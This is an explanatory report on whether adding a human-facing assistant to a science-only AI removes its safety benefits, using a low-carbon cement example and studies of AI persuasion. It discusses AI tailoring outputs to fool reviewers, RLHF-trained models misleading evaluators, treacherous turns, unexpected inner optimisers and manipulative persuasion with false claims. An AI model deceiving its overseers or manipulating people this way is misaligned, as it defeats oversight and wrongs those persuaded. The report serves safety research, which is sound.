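# Does handing deployment work to human-facing AI undo the safety benefit of science-only AI?

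## Science-only AI and the work left after a discovery

A science-only AI, also called STEM AI, is a system that works only on science, engineering and mathematics and has no detailed models of people. The idea comes from AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. Its proponents reason that a system that knows very little about people would be poorly equipped to deceive or manipulate them. No general system of this kind is publicly known. The closest existing systems are narrow tools such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. General assistants, by contrast, are broadly trained AI systems that converse with people, model them and can carry out many kinds of task.

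### What the restriction consists of

In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) described STEM AI as a model trained purely on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics. During training, developers also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a trained network computes internally, to make sure that the model "isn't thinking about anything outside of its sandbox". Both the restricted training and the inspection matter, because choosing the training problems determines what the model sees but not what it works out for itself.

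Hubinger was not confident that this would be enough. He expected that the best possible STEM AI, trained to the limit, would have convergent instrumental goals, such as gaining resources, which help with almost any other goal and would set the system against people. The proposal's safety therefore depends on preventing such goals from arising in practice, which he thought might be considerably easier in a system that does not model humans. He also found a gap in the sandbox, since a model that considers only technical matters could still build a second model that considers other things. As possible remedies, he suggested either ruling out all internal optimisation (any search by the model for the best means to some end) or permitting only myopic optimisation, where the model picks each output by a fixed standard and ignores the output's consequences.

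Hubinger was more hopeful about the benefits. He wrote that solving problems like protein folding or nanotechnology could cure major illnesses and be worth more economically than anything other forms of advanced AI would yield. The big exception is alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. A STEM AI cannot help with this because its safety comes from never thinking about people, which rules out thinking about how to align an AI with them. Hubinger worried that its inventions might make other advanced AI easier to build without making that AI safer.

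An older design, the behaviorist genie, restricts how an AI models minds, rather than which subjects it learns. Arbital, a website of reference articles on AI alignment, uses "genie" for an AI that carries out commands. A behaviorist genie can model minds only with an approved class of simple models, so it would lack detailed models of humans, other AIs and possibly itself. It could still be extremely good with material objects and technology.

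One might build a science-only AI in two broad ways. In the more ambitious version, the system detects when a problem it is working on threatens to become a problem about minds, and routes that problem to the approved models. The other version is an AI that does not improve itself and runs on algorithms its makers understand. They shape its capabilities piece by piece so that it is poor at modelling people. Both versions need a reliable way to tell when the system is modelling a human. Arbital includes modelling anything that humans partly affect, a very broad category that covers traffic and the price of steel.

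Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, commented under the Arbital article that the concept was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth much thought while more urgent work remained. One of his reasons was that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. This worry is fair, and it explains the appeal of pairing the restricted system with a general assistant, which would supply the missing usefulness.

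Two recent proposals have names similar to "science-only AI" but restrict something other than the AI's knowledge of people. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) sets out a "Scientist AI", an idea associated with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It would generate causal theories to explain data and give probabilities for the answers to questions, with no persistent goals or plans of its own. This restricts the AI's agency but does not stop it from studying people. *AI and World Models* (2026) adds an "Engineer AI", which could only design devices, each with a theory simple enough to support proofs that the device is safe. Ordinary non-AI software would check the proofs. The Engineer AI's subject matter is closer to that of science-only AI, but its safety comes from the proofs rather than from ignorance of people.

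### Human models come in degrees

A human model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what people think, want, approve of or do. The main argument for doing without such models comes from *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 post by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. The post distinguishes what people want on reflection from the procedures they use to judge outcomes, such as approving of whatever looks good in the time available. Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" to mean models of these procedures, for example a machine-learning model that predicts very accurately whether people would say yes or no to a description of an outcome. They also include models of other parts of human thought and behaviour, even ones that nobody designed to capture preferences.

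Human modelling is hard to eliminate entirely. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of designing a mass transit system, a task that concerns human passengers before any training starts. Even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about whoever set it. Developers can still reduce the amount of human modelling. An AI trained in a virtual environment seems much less likely to acquire human models than one trained on human text and video.

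In a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, suggested replacing the yes-or-no question with a scale from 0 to 10. His main claim was that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and much less on where the training feedback comes from. People could help train a system that was excellent at physics but still knew little about people.

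Garrabrant raised an objection that Shah partly accepted. Some training methods have people judge how a system reaches its answers as well as the answers themselves, and a system trained this way will pick up information about its supervisors whatever it is working on. Shah guessed that this might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten (he said at once that he had made the number up), but add only something like 1% in a sales or marketing system. The two guesses are consistent if both systems gain about the same amount. For example, if the physics system starts with 1 unit of human information and the sales system with 1,000, feedback on process would take them to 10 and 1,010, and the physics system would still have far less.

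If Shah is right, a plan to add an assistant cannot rely on better training to move the assistant far down the scale. Persuading people is at the sales end, and the work itself puts any system that does it well high on the scale.

Shah also doubted that the low end was reachable for general scientific reasoning. AlphaFold showed that it was reachable for some problems, but he would have bet against a general version, because learning to reason from human examples is so much easier than discovering reasoning from scratch. Garrabrant agreed that the route was unlikely to work but thought it deserved attention anyway. Asking what an assistant adds requires assuming that the route works.

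### From a solved problem to a better future

Kumar and Garrabrant list "usefulness" first among the difficulties with avoiding human models. Somebody with a working science-only AI would face this difficulty at both the start and the end of the work.

At the start, people have vague aims ("make construction less polluting"), but the system needs exact tasks. Only an AI that models people can fill in much of what they leave unsaid. A critic who replied to the post put this in terms of bits. Each bit of information about what people want halves the set of behaviours the system might adopt, so *n* bits shrink the set by a factor of 2<sup>n</sup>. The most useful system is the one that obtains and correctly interprets the most bits. Such a system would understand people very well, and withholding the bits would make it less useful.

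The problem at the back end is that solving a precisely specified task does not by itself change the world. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that an AI has solved theorem proving or atom-by-atom manufacturing, and ask how anyone would use it to bring about a good future, or even a better one. Giving everyone, or a chosen few, access to the system would not obviously achieve that. They had no answer in 2019. In the 2021 discussion, Garrabrant mentioned a plan to have the AI invent brain-scanning technology so that simulated human thinkers could work on the remaining problems, but he called it silly and offered it only as a proof of concept. A participant who was not fully convinced asked for another plausible story. Garrabrant replied that he could not give a good one in terms of physics as it exists today, though the approach did not seem to him obviously bad in principle.

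They did set a condition for the front end. The job of turning useful aims into well-specified technical tasks must be done "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". This is because, if a system with rich human models writes the tasks, information about people and whatever the system is trying to achieve with it could enter the part of the project that was supposed to be free of both.

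The back end, which this report calls adoption work, is what must happen between a technical result and its use: persuading people to accept it, drafting the policies that allow it, and coordinating the organisations that have to act together. This section considers the proposal that people hand this work to a general assistant, not whether they could do it all without AI help. Handing it over drops Kumar and Garrabrant's condition at the back end. It also drops the condition at the front end, because people who refuse a result usually say why, and their reasons become the next specification.

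### A low-carbon cement

Suppose a science-only AI is asked to find a cement that is as strong and durable as ordinary cement but produces far less carbon dioxide when it is made. The AI returns a recipe, a firing schedule for the kiln, predicted strengths at various ages and a programme of tests. The chemistry is right, but no one has poured any of the cement yet.

Someone first has to convince the builders, who know how the usual cement behaves on a cold morning and have to pay if a slab cracks. An honest case would include the ways in which the new cement is worse.

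The local building code may also have to change. Suppose it permits cements by listing their ingredients, and the new ingredient isn't on the list. Someone must draft an amendment, decide which tests a cement has to pass and for how long, and get a committee to vote for it. These choices are partly technical, but they are also about who bears the risk if the tests miss something.

The last problem is that each party is waiting for another to act first. The producer will not refit a kiln without orders. Builders will not order a product that their insurers refuse to cover, and the insurers are waiting for a standard. The standards body wants several years of results from real buildings, which do not exist because no builder has ordered the cement. All of them may privately think the cement is good. A machine-checked proof of its strength, which an Engineer AI might supply, would help persuade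 the standards body but do little to break the deadlock.

AI is already being used to develop concrete. MIT News' *AI stirs up the recipe for concrete in MIT study*, from June 2025, describes a machine-learning framework that sorts candidate materials by their physical and chemical properties to find partial substitutes for cement. Some of the most interesting were ceramics, such as old tiles. Meta (2025) used an AI-designed concrete at its own new data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. Fully testing a new mix took days and weeks, and some substitute materials perform differently depending on their source and the time of year. But Meta was also the customer, so one of the parties who would normally need persuading already supported the project.

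The wider market looks more like the invented case. According to MIT's *AI Playbook Aims to Reduce Concrete’s Carbon Emissions* (2026), many low-carbon concretes already exist, but building designers hesitate to use unproven ones or do not know which are available in their region. The organisers plan a playbook that uses AI to point designers to products that suit their needs. This is modest adoption work, and they are already giving part of it to AI.

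Suppose a general assistant handles all the adoption work for the invented cement. It writes to builders, drafts the amendment and looks for terms on which the producer and the insurers would commit at the same time. When builders tell it that the cement sets too slowly, it passes a new target for setting time to the science-only AI, which adjusts the recipe. The combined system includes both AIs, the people who use them and the information that passes between them. The science-only AI still has almost no human model, but the assistant has a detailed one and talks to everybody who has a say.

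The objection to this arrangement is that it brings back the hazards the restriction was meant to prevent, along with the usefulness it had removed. The science-only AI was safe because it could not predict or influence people. The combined system can do both, and it has a stream of new technology to use.

Defenders of this arrangement answer that a human-facing AI can be useful in a narrow role. It could do only specified tasks to help people adopt a discovery, with limits on its goals, inputs, outputs and powers, while the discovery itself would still come from a system that never learned what its examiners like to see. In their view, the only system with knowledge about people would then be the one where overseers expect that knowledge and can monitor it.

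## Which safety benefits survive when a human-facing assistant is added

The defenders' answer is enough only for the benefits of avoiding human models that depend on the science-only AI alone. For example, if a programmer makes a mistake in the science-only AI's objective, how badly it fails depends on what it knows, and an assistant running elsewhere doesn't change that. Other benefits depend on what reaches the people who make the decisions, and adding an assistant can remove those even if the science-only AI stays the same.

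*Thoughts on Human Models* lists four problems with AI systems that model humans: audits that are less independent, bugs with worse consequences, simulated minds that might matter morally, and unexpected agents inside the system. The post includes manipulation under bugs, but manipulation needs separate treatment here because persuading people is the assistant's job. Garrabrant later gave another reason to avoid human models, which he considers stronger than anything in the original post.

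### Independent audits

A human audit of an AI's output is independent if the output was not shaped by knowledge of what the auditor tends to approve. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine developers who want an AI to design the transit system for a new city. They test it on made-up city data, then on stranger made-up data, and each time it returns a sensible-looking plan with supporting arguments and metrics. Whether they should trust it with the real city depends partly on whether it models people. A system that knows a lot about transit and little about people can make a plan look good mainly by making it good. A system with an accurate model of its reviewers can also tailor the plan to what they tend to approve, and if an attractive bad plan is easier to compose than a good one, the reviewers should expect to be fooled. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by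 studying past papers instead of the material, so that a high mark is weak evidence of what the student knows.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose the science-only AI proposes 100 cement recipes, of which 20 are good. Reviewers pass 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, so 18 good recipes and 8 bad ones pass. Of the 26 recipes that pass, 69% are good.

Now an assistant writes the presentation, having learned which graphs reassure this committee and which questions the committee forgets to ask. Good recipes pass as often as before, but 60% of the bad ones now pass. The committee approves 18 good recipes and 48 bad ones, so the probability that an approved recipe is good falls to 18/66, or 27%.

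In general, if *g* is the share of designs that are good, *a* the share of good designs that pass and *b* the share of bad designs that pass, then

P(good, given a pass) = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

The ratio *a*/*b* measures how strongly a pass indicates that a recipe is good. In the first case it is 9, so a pass turns odds of 1 to 4 into odds of 9 to 4. In the second it is 1.5, so the committee learns very little from a pass, which raises the chance that a recipe is good from 20% to about 27%. Approvals have meanwhile risen from 26 to 66, so anyone who judged the project by its approvals would think it was going well.

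The recipes are the same in both cases, and the science-only AI knows no more about people in the second case than in the first. Audit independence therefore depends on the whole arrangement, and adding the assistant can eliminate it.

The obvious fix is to also show reviewers the science-only AI's unedited recipe, firing schedule and predicted strengths. How much this helps depends on how reviewers use them.

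| What the reviewers do | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read only the technical output | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Read only the tuned presentation | 90% | 60% | 27% |
| Read both, and let the technical output settle half of the verdicts | 90% | 35% | 39% |
| Read both, and let the technical output settle nine verdicts in ten | 90% | 15% | 60% |
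| Split into two panels, one for each document, and require both to agree | 81% | 6% | 77% |

Giving the same reviewers both the technical recipe and the assistant's presentation helps only a little, because a reviewer who reads the presentation first may find in the recipe what the presentation led them to expect. Two separate panels do much better, although they reject more good designs, and the 77% figure assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If the presentation panel passes everything the technical panel passes, it contributes nothing and the figure falls back to 69%. Most of the protection comes from having someone reach a verdict on the recipe before seeing the presentation.

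This only works if people can read the technical output. Suppose it is so obscure that reviewers working from it alone pass 60% of good designs and 30% of bad ones. A design that passes then has a 33% chance of being good, hardly better than under the tuned presentation. If the assistant honestly explained each design's strengths and weaknesses, so that reviewers passed 90% of good designs and only 5% of bad ones, that chance would rise to 82%. The damage therefore comes from the assistant aiming for approval rather than from its explaining the designs.

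Some experimental evidence supports this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model towards answers that people rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward of this sort with training on a perfect one, which tracked whether the answer was correct. Under the perfect reward, the models were correct more often, while human approval rose only slightly or fell. Evaluators' false positives (wrong answers accepted as right) rose much less than under the imperfect reward. The paper concludes that the imperfect reward trains a model to exploit human weaknesses and persuade evaluators even when it is wrong.

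Both kinds of training started from language models, which contain a good deal of information about people, and the reward made the difference. This somewhat strengthens the case for an assistant, since it suggests that a system can understand its readers without learning to fool them. But the right reward is hard to find for a task like writing a letter to a builder, which has no answer key as a question-answering task does. The natural way to score the letter is by whether the builder agrees with it, which would again train the system to seek approval.

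The same experiments show why someone would want an assistant. On the question-answering task, the models trained for correctness never learned to improve their explanations, which were generally unconvincing, and evaluators tended to mark the answers "unsure". People could respond the same way to a science-only AI without an assistant to explain its answers.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that auditors are not fully safe even without human models. When reviewers reject a flawed design, developers debug the system and try again, and over many rounds this favours flaws the reviewers miss. Suppose that each bad recipe gets up to five reviews, is altered but not really improved after each rejection, and has an independent 10% chance of passing each review. About 41% of bad recipes eventually pass, almost all good ones do, and a passing recipe is good with probability 38%. This estimate is too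 pessimistic, because some rejections lead to real repairs. Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that this selection pressure is weaker than in a system that models its reviewers. Without such a model, people have to reject and rework a design every time, while a system with a model of the committee can try thousands of versions on it before submitting one. An assistant that collects objections and sends them back as new targets would speed up the human review cycle too.

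### Distance from manipulation

The audit argument also applies to behaviour that nobody planned to audit. Kumar and Garrabrant mention an AI that breaks into supposedly secure systems, hides its activity or manipulates its operators. A good model of human psychology makes all of these easier, because it helps the AI predict what mistakes people will make, which loopholes they will overlook and how they will respond. The post describes human modelling as very close to human manipulation "in design space", meaning that a small change to a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

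By 2021 Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what "close" should mean. He thought modeling people was close to manipulating them in the sense that a system doing the first could drift into the second, but he had come to care more about whether an overseer can tell which a system is doing. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish a very capable system thinking about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that thinks about people in order to manipulate them from one that thinks about them for legitimate reasons. This was now his strongest reason for avoiding human models, and he noted that the 2019 post had left it out.

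Overseers of a science-only AI can treat any detailed thought about people as a warning sign, whatever its purpose. This test is useless for an assistant, which routinely thinks about people. An honest letter to a nervous builder and a manipulative one both require understanding what makes the builder nervous, so overseers would have to judge what the assistant is using that understanding for.

Even the check by topic was only a hope when Garrabrant proposed it. He imagined using something like mutual information to measure how much the system's internals reveal about people. He compared this to training a credit-scoring model until nobody can recover an applicant's race from its final layer. But he thought ordinary mutual information was the wrong measure and impossible to compute in practice, and that the right concept did not exist yet. Another participant suggested discounting whatever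 physics and other background facts would already explain.

Shah agreed that overseers have a harder job when a system's legitimate work resembles manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that they could do it. He argued for systems that learn about people because he expected oversight to be good enough to stop them from manipulating anybody. The methods the two discussed included training on adversarial examples, looking inside a network for signs of deception, and checking what a system would have done in other circumstances. If Shah is right, overseers can watch the assistant too, and adding it reduces safety moderately, whereas Garrabrant's view implies that the assistant brings back the kind of thinking that nobody can check.

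After the assistant is added, overseers can still use the check by topic to inspect the science-only AI, but that check does not protect anybody from the assistant. Defenders can fairly reply that overseers need the harder check, judging the purpose of thoughts about people, only for the assistant, which doesn't have to be good at chemistry. This is better than having a single general AI, where overseers would have to apply the harder check to the same system that invents the technology, but it is worse than having no assistant.

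One possible compromise is an assistant that knows only a little about people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* allows for such an exception, letting the AI model some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough to manipulate them psychologically. An assistant like this might be able to turn a builder's complaint into a target for the material's setting time. It seems less promising for persuasion, which depends mostly on understanding why someone hesitates.

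### Milder failures from bugs

Developers may have a correct theory of how to build a safe AI and still implement it wrongly. Kumar and Garrabrant would like every system that differs slightly from the intended design to be safe, because the first system built will probably be one of these. They argue that a bug is less dangerous in a system that knows little about what people want, because the system has little of that knowledge to use when something goes wrong.

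Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a flipped sign. Suppose a mistake leaves an AI optimising some objective without limit, with a plus turned into a minus. If the objective was about solving puzzles, the AI would be very bad at puzzles, but if it encoded what people value, the AI would work towards what they most want to avoid. Kumar and Garrabrant claim that, whatever the risk of catastrophe from bugs, the very worst outcomes depend on information about people. They don't claim that human models make catastrophe more likely overall.

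This benefit survives for the science-only AI's own bugs. If the sign of its objective were flipped, it would return the weakest cement it could find, and the first test cylinder would crumble in the laboratory. But the assistant can have bugs too, and those bugs can affect how it uses human preferences. A flipped sign might lead it to send each builder the argument most likely to put that builder off, though somebody would probably notice. A more worrying mistake would be for the developers to reward signed approvals when they meant informed ones, because there would be no obvious failure and the approval figures would look excellent for a while.

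How much harm a bug in the assistant could cause depends on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can only draft letters for a person to send could do less harm than one that contacts builders itself and sets tasks for the science-only AI. If the assistant can set those tasks, a bug in it could misdirect all of the science-only AI's technical ability, and the science-only AI's good behaviour would offer little protection.

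Threats are a related danger. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that if an AI knows what people value and cares about satisfying those values, outsiders can gain something from it by threatening those people. They would have little to gain if the AI cared only about kiln temperatures. An assistant that cares about its clients is therefore more open to this pressure than one that drafts text without any stake in the result.

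### Simulated minds and unexpected agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for mistreating simulated beings that matter morally, for example because they can feel pain. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI that models people is more likely to create such beings by accident. People matter morally, and an accurate model of a person might share whatever makes them matter.

Simulating people in enough detail that the simulations can suffer is equally harmful whichever system does it. If a human-facing assistant tests 20 drafts of a building-code amendment on detailed simulations of 12 committee members, it runs 240 simulations. If those simulations can suffer, keeping the science-only AI from running any doesn't help them. Adding the assistant therefore loses this safety benefit to the extent that the assistant uses such detailed models. It may well not need them, because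 a fairly crude model of a committee member is enough to write a decent letter. Nobody knows how detailed a model has to be before it matters morally.

It would be very hard to guarantee that none of an AI's computations is a person. Arbital describes a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. The test would have to cover every model the AI might consider, have no loopholes, and still pass enough harmless computations for the AI to do its work. Meeting these requirements would be harder for an assistant than for an AI that stays away from people, because an assistant would use models of people, which are the hardest to judge.

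A system that has to predict people could produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so predicting them accurately may involve searching through possible goal-directed reasoners, and one of these could become an active part of the system with aims that nobody chose. Kumar and Garrabrant judge this extra risk to be small. Hubinger also suggests that modelling an agent such as a human makes a model more likely to become agentic itself.

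The science-only AI keeps whatever advantage it has in avoiding unwanted optimisers, and the assistant brings its own risk. But the advantage may not exist. In the 2021 conversation, Garrabrant said that a system which can't learn how to reason from people has to discover it through something like a large evolutionary search. Searching a larger space makes the problem of unwanted optimisers worse, and people would find the resulting thought processes harder to follow. He thought the restriction might still be safer, but he would not say so with confidence, because the two approaches carry different kinds of risk. He also expected powerful systems to contain inner optimisers either way, mixed into code that nobody understands. Giving up this benefit would therefore probably not lose much.

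### How much benefit there was to lose

All of this assumes that the restriction makes the science-only AI much safer. Christiano doubted that in his comment on the Arbital article. He found it hard to imagine an AI that people could more or less control until it started thinking about people. If thinking about people were enough to cause trouble, he wrote, something must be deeply wrong with the system, and it would probably cause harm one way or another. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs is a natural reply. They expect the first powerful systems to have serious undiscovered faults, and a restriction that makes those faults less harmful is worth having even if it fixes none of them.

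Shah accepted most of the case for the restricted design when a system is only somewhat more capable than people. The usual fear is a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its overseers, and a system that knows nothing about people would struggle to carry one out. For systems far beyond human ability, the restricted design frightened him more than training under close human oversight, which he could at least hope had made the system really try to help. If a restricted system that capable wanted more resources, it would have a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn on them.

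Garrabrant answered that people would need the restricted design only until it had produced something that made a safer next step possible, and that human values would have to be brought in at some point anyway. Shah was content to postpone the problem this way. But neither had a good sense of how capable the system would have to be. Garrabrant's own example of a use for it, which involved turning Jupiter into a computer, might already require the kind of system Shah feared.

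If Shah is right, restricting an AI to science is most valuable over a limited range of ability, and adding an assistant could narrow that range. He argues that a system within the range is safe because it hasn't learned about people and would have to start from very little. A science-only AI that regularly receives people's objections, even in technical form, starts with somewhat more knowledge of people.

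Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned whether a sufficiently useful system could stay ignorant of humans and of itself. In late 2021 Richard Ngo, who was working on AI governance, asked him which mental steps were necessary to invent working nanotechnology. Yudkowsky listed discarding the generalisations behind one's earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, working out which questions to ask, and making plans to answer them. The system would have to do this in unfamiliar areas where simulating a billion training examples would be infeasible. He then asked why anything so powerful would fail to notice itself or the presence of humans in the world.

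Ngo replied that he expected people to find increasingly clever ways to combine narrow systems, for instance by training one to generate practice data for another. Yudkowsky answered that if there is too little data to train a system, there is also too little to train another to generate that data. Ngo also predicted that mathematics would be like the board game Go, which programs had mastered with less deep thinking than many people expected. Yudkowsky agreed that mathematics was probably shallower than science. The prediction matters here only if the mathematics comes from a system that has learned little about people. If a language model trained on human text excelled at mathematics, that would not show whether such a system could too.

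Ngo's best reply was that science may depend on flashes of insight, produced by pattern-matching that has little to do with the insight's consequences in the world. A system could then make discoveries without being the sort of planner that notices its operators. Yudkowsky thought this was false. He said insights come to people who were looking in the right places, and that past success and failure had trained their intuition about where to look. Ngo conceded that discovery in human scientists is probably more deliberate than he had suggested, but pointed out that evolution has hardly optimised people for science. It has optimised them heavily for sport, where a coach sets the exercises but the player relies almost entirely on trained intuition. A machine trained hard enough on science might also rely mostly on intuition.

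Ngo's position is weaker than Yudkowsky's for open-ended work like nanotechnology, and he admitted that walking through the steps had made Yudkowsky's view more compelling to him. Ngo's position is much stronger for low-carbon cement, where developers can state the target in numbers and test the candidates. The restriction therefore looks most achievable for modest inventions. A science-only AI was also least likely to be dangerous for those inventions, so adding an assistant could remove less safety benefit.

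A system might also be dangerous without knowing about people. A participant in the 2021 discussion asked about an AI that studies agents in general, and suggested that it might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant found such an AI scary, though less so than one that models people. He worried more that no system could do anything very powerful without thinking about agents. Shah agreed that developers who take this approach should probably forbid reasoning about agents in general as well. This restriction would make the science-only AI safer but even less capable, leaving more work for an assistant.

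A footnote in Hubinger's paper partly answers his objection that a confined model could build an unconfined one. He notes that every proposal for controlling what goes on inside an AI has trouble extending its guarantees to models that the AI creates, though the restricted design has more trouble than most. He also hoped that the absence of human models would make it easier to ban internal optimisation or keep it myopic.

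Whether those remedies leave a useful scientist depends on how discovery works, which Ngo and Yudkowsky dispute. Developers could forbid long-range planning and lose little if discovery is mostly trained pattern-matching, but the ban could remove the ability they wanted if discovery requires deliberate plans about which questions to pursue. Having people monitor the AI instead would take a lot of work. Arbital describes a design in which human monitors approve each new subject before the AI may model it, and warns that the AI might try to open a new area of human modelling once per second, which would give the monitors 86,400 requests a day to check.

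Adding the assistant makes this objection more pressing, because the operators then supply an unconfined model themselves. The combined system would contain one even if the science-only AI were guaranteed never to build one.

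## How persuasion by AI works and how strong it is

The harm an unconfined assistant could do depends partly on how strongly it can persuade people and how much it must know about them to do so. Experiments published since 2025 provide fairly good evidence on both questions for short text conversations about politics. Evidence is much more limited for the decisions that a builder or a standards body makes.

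### From explaining a result to steering a person

The least demanding kind of persuasion is an explanation written for a general audience. For the low-carbon cement, the assistant would write one plain account of what the material contains, how strong it becomes and how slowly it sets in the cold. It needs to know what ordinary readers already understand and where they get lost, but it doesn't need to know about any particular person or predict whether anyone will agree. This might be a 3 on Shah's 0-to-10 scale of human modelling.

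Answering one builder's objections takes more. She may complain about the price when her real worry is her insurer, and the assistant has to notice this before it can offer evidence that helps. A system that does this well models what one person believes and fears, so perhaps it belongs at 6. Near 10 is a system that considers everything it might write and picks the message most likely to make her sign. It needs a model that predicts her behaviour from the message, which is very close to what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted to keep out. (All three numbers are rough guesses, like Shah's own.)

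*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation by the process used. In rational persuasion, the persuader is open about the goal, offers facts and sound reasons, and lets the other person think them over. Manipulation bypasses that person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. It wrongs people even when it fails or when the outcome is good for them.

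This line doesn't fall at a fixed point on the scale. A leaflet written for everybody can contain lies, and a good doctor may know a patient's fears well and use that knowledge only to explain things better. But reviewers can judge an explanation by its accuracy, and a reply by whether it answers the objection. A message picked for its predicted effect doesn't have to meet either standard. The assistant sends whatever scores best, whether that is a true argument or an invented deadline. The danger of manipulation is therefore greatest at the top of the scale, where only a separate rule about honesty would stop it.

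*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes a borderline case. The experiment added a second AI to a text chat about healthy eating. This AI was also a target of the persuasion, and it visibly accepted the advice partway through, to test whether the human participant would conform. One suggested use is to calm people's anxiety about a new technology by showing them an AI that has already accepted it. But an AI's change of mind is not evidence of whether a new cement will crack. If it persuades a builder to use the cement, it does so through social pressure, which is closer to exploiting a weakness than to giving her a reason.

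### Contests with expert humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares leading AI models with people of proven persuasive skill. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 paid online participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human. The researchers used a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political, as the baseline for each effect.

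The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI's lead was 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and 5.9 over professional canvassers. Among participants who began opposed to a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

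The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Coaching brought no statistically significant improvement. The AI normally replied almost at once with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across humans and AIs, the average number of claims predicted most of the variation in persuasive effect.

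A fourth experiment measured behaviour by having 18 professional canvassers compete with an AI to persuade people to give Save the Children part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, increased it by 21.3 pence.

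Most of the effect on opinions wore off. In a follow-up survey five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

The fading of persuasion protects delayed decisions more than immediate ones. A committee that votes on a building code months after hearing from the assistant has time to cool off, but a builder who signs an order at the end of the conversation is still bound by it after her enthusiasm has gone.

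### What makes an AI persuasive, and the cost in accuracy

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes one AI more persuasive than another. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. About a month later, 36–42% of one model's immediate effect remained.

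Personalization made the models only slightly more persuasive. The researchers gave models a participant's starting opinion and reasons, and trained some systems on data that also included age, politics and other personal details. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. However, Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. Long use might also give an assistant more information about a person than a survey form can.

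Still, the finding weakens the case for withholding personal data from an assistant as a safeguard. Doing so would have made the models in these experiments only slightly less persuasive. All of them had learned a lot about people in general from human text, and that knowledge, combined with relevant facts, seems to have been enough to make them persuasive.

Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence worked best of the eight strategies tested. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the prompt only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Training also increased persuasion. A version of GPT-4o learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and this predictor picked one. The method added 2.3 points for open models and made a small one as persuasive as a much larger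 commercial system.

The predictor is itself a model of humans, and its success shows that developers with modest resources can already reach the top of the scale. But it added well under one point on average for commercial models that had already been extensively trained.

These gains usually came with more errors. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The predictor made the open models' claims about two percentage points less accurate. A system combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt and training would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average condition in the study had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, so the combined system would make roughly six or seven false claims per conversation instead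 of one.

False claims look more like a by-product of the models making so many claims than the reason the models persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told one model to fabricate information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. In another test, they trained open models to imitate the most persuasive past conversations, which improved accuracy by nearly five points without significantly changing persuasiveness. A developer could probably insist on accuracy without making a model much less persuasive, provided that checking the claims didn't greatly reduce their number.

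Even an AI limited to fewer claims would be a capable assistant. In the 2026 experiments, the slowed-down AI made a third as many claims as the unrestricted one and still matched coached debating champions, a level of skill few cement producers have on staff.

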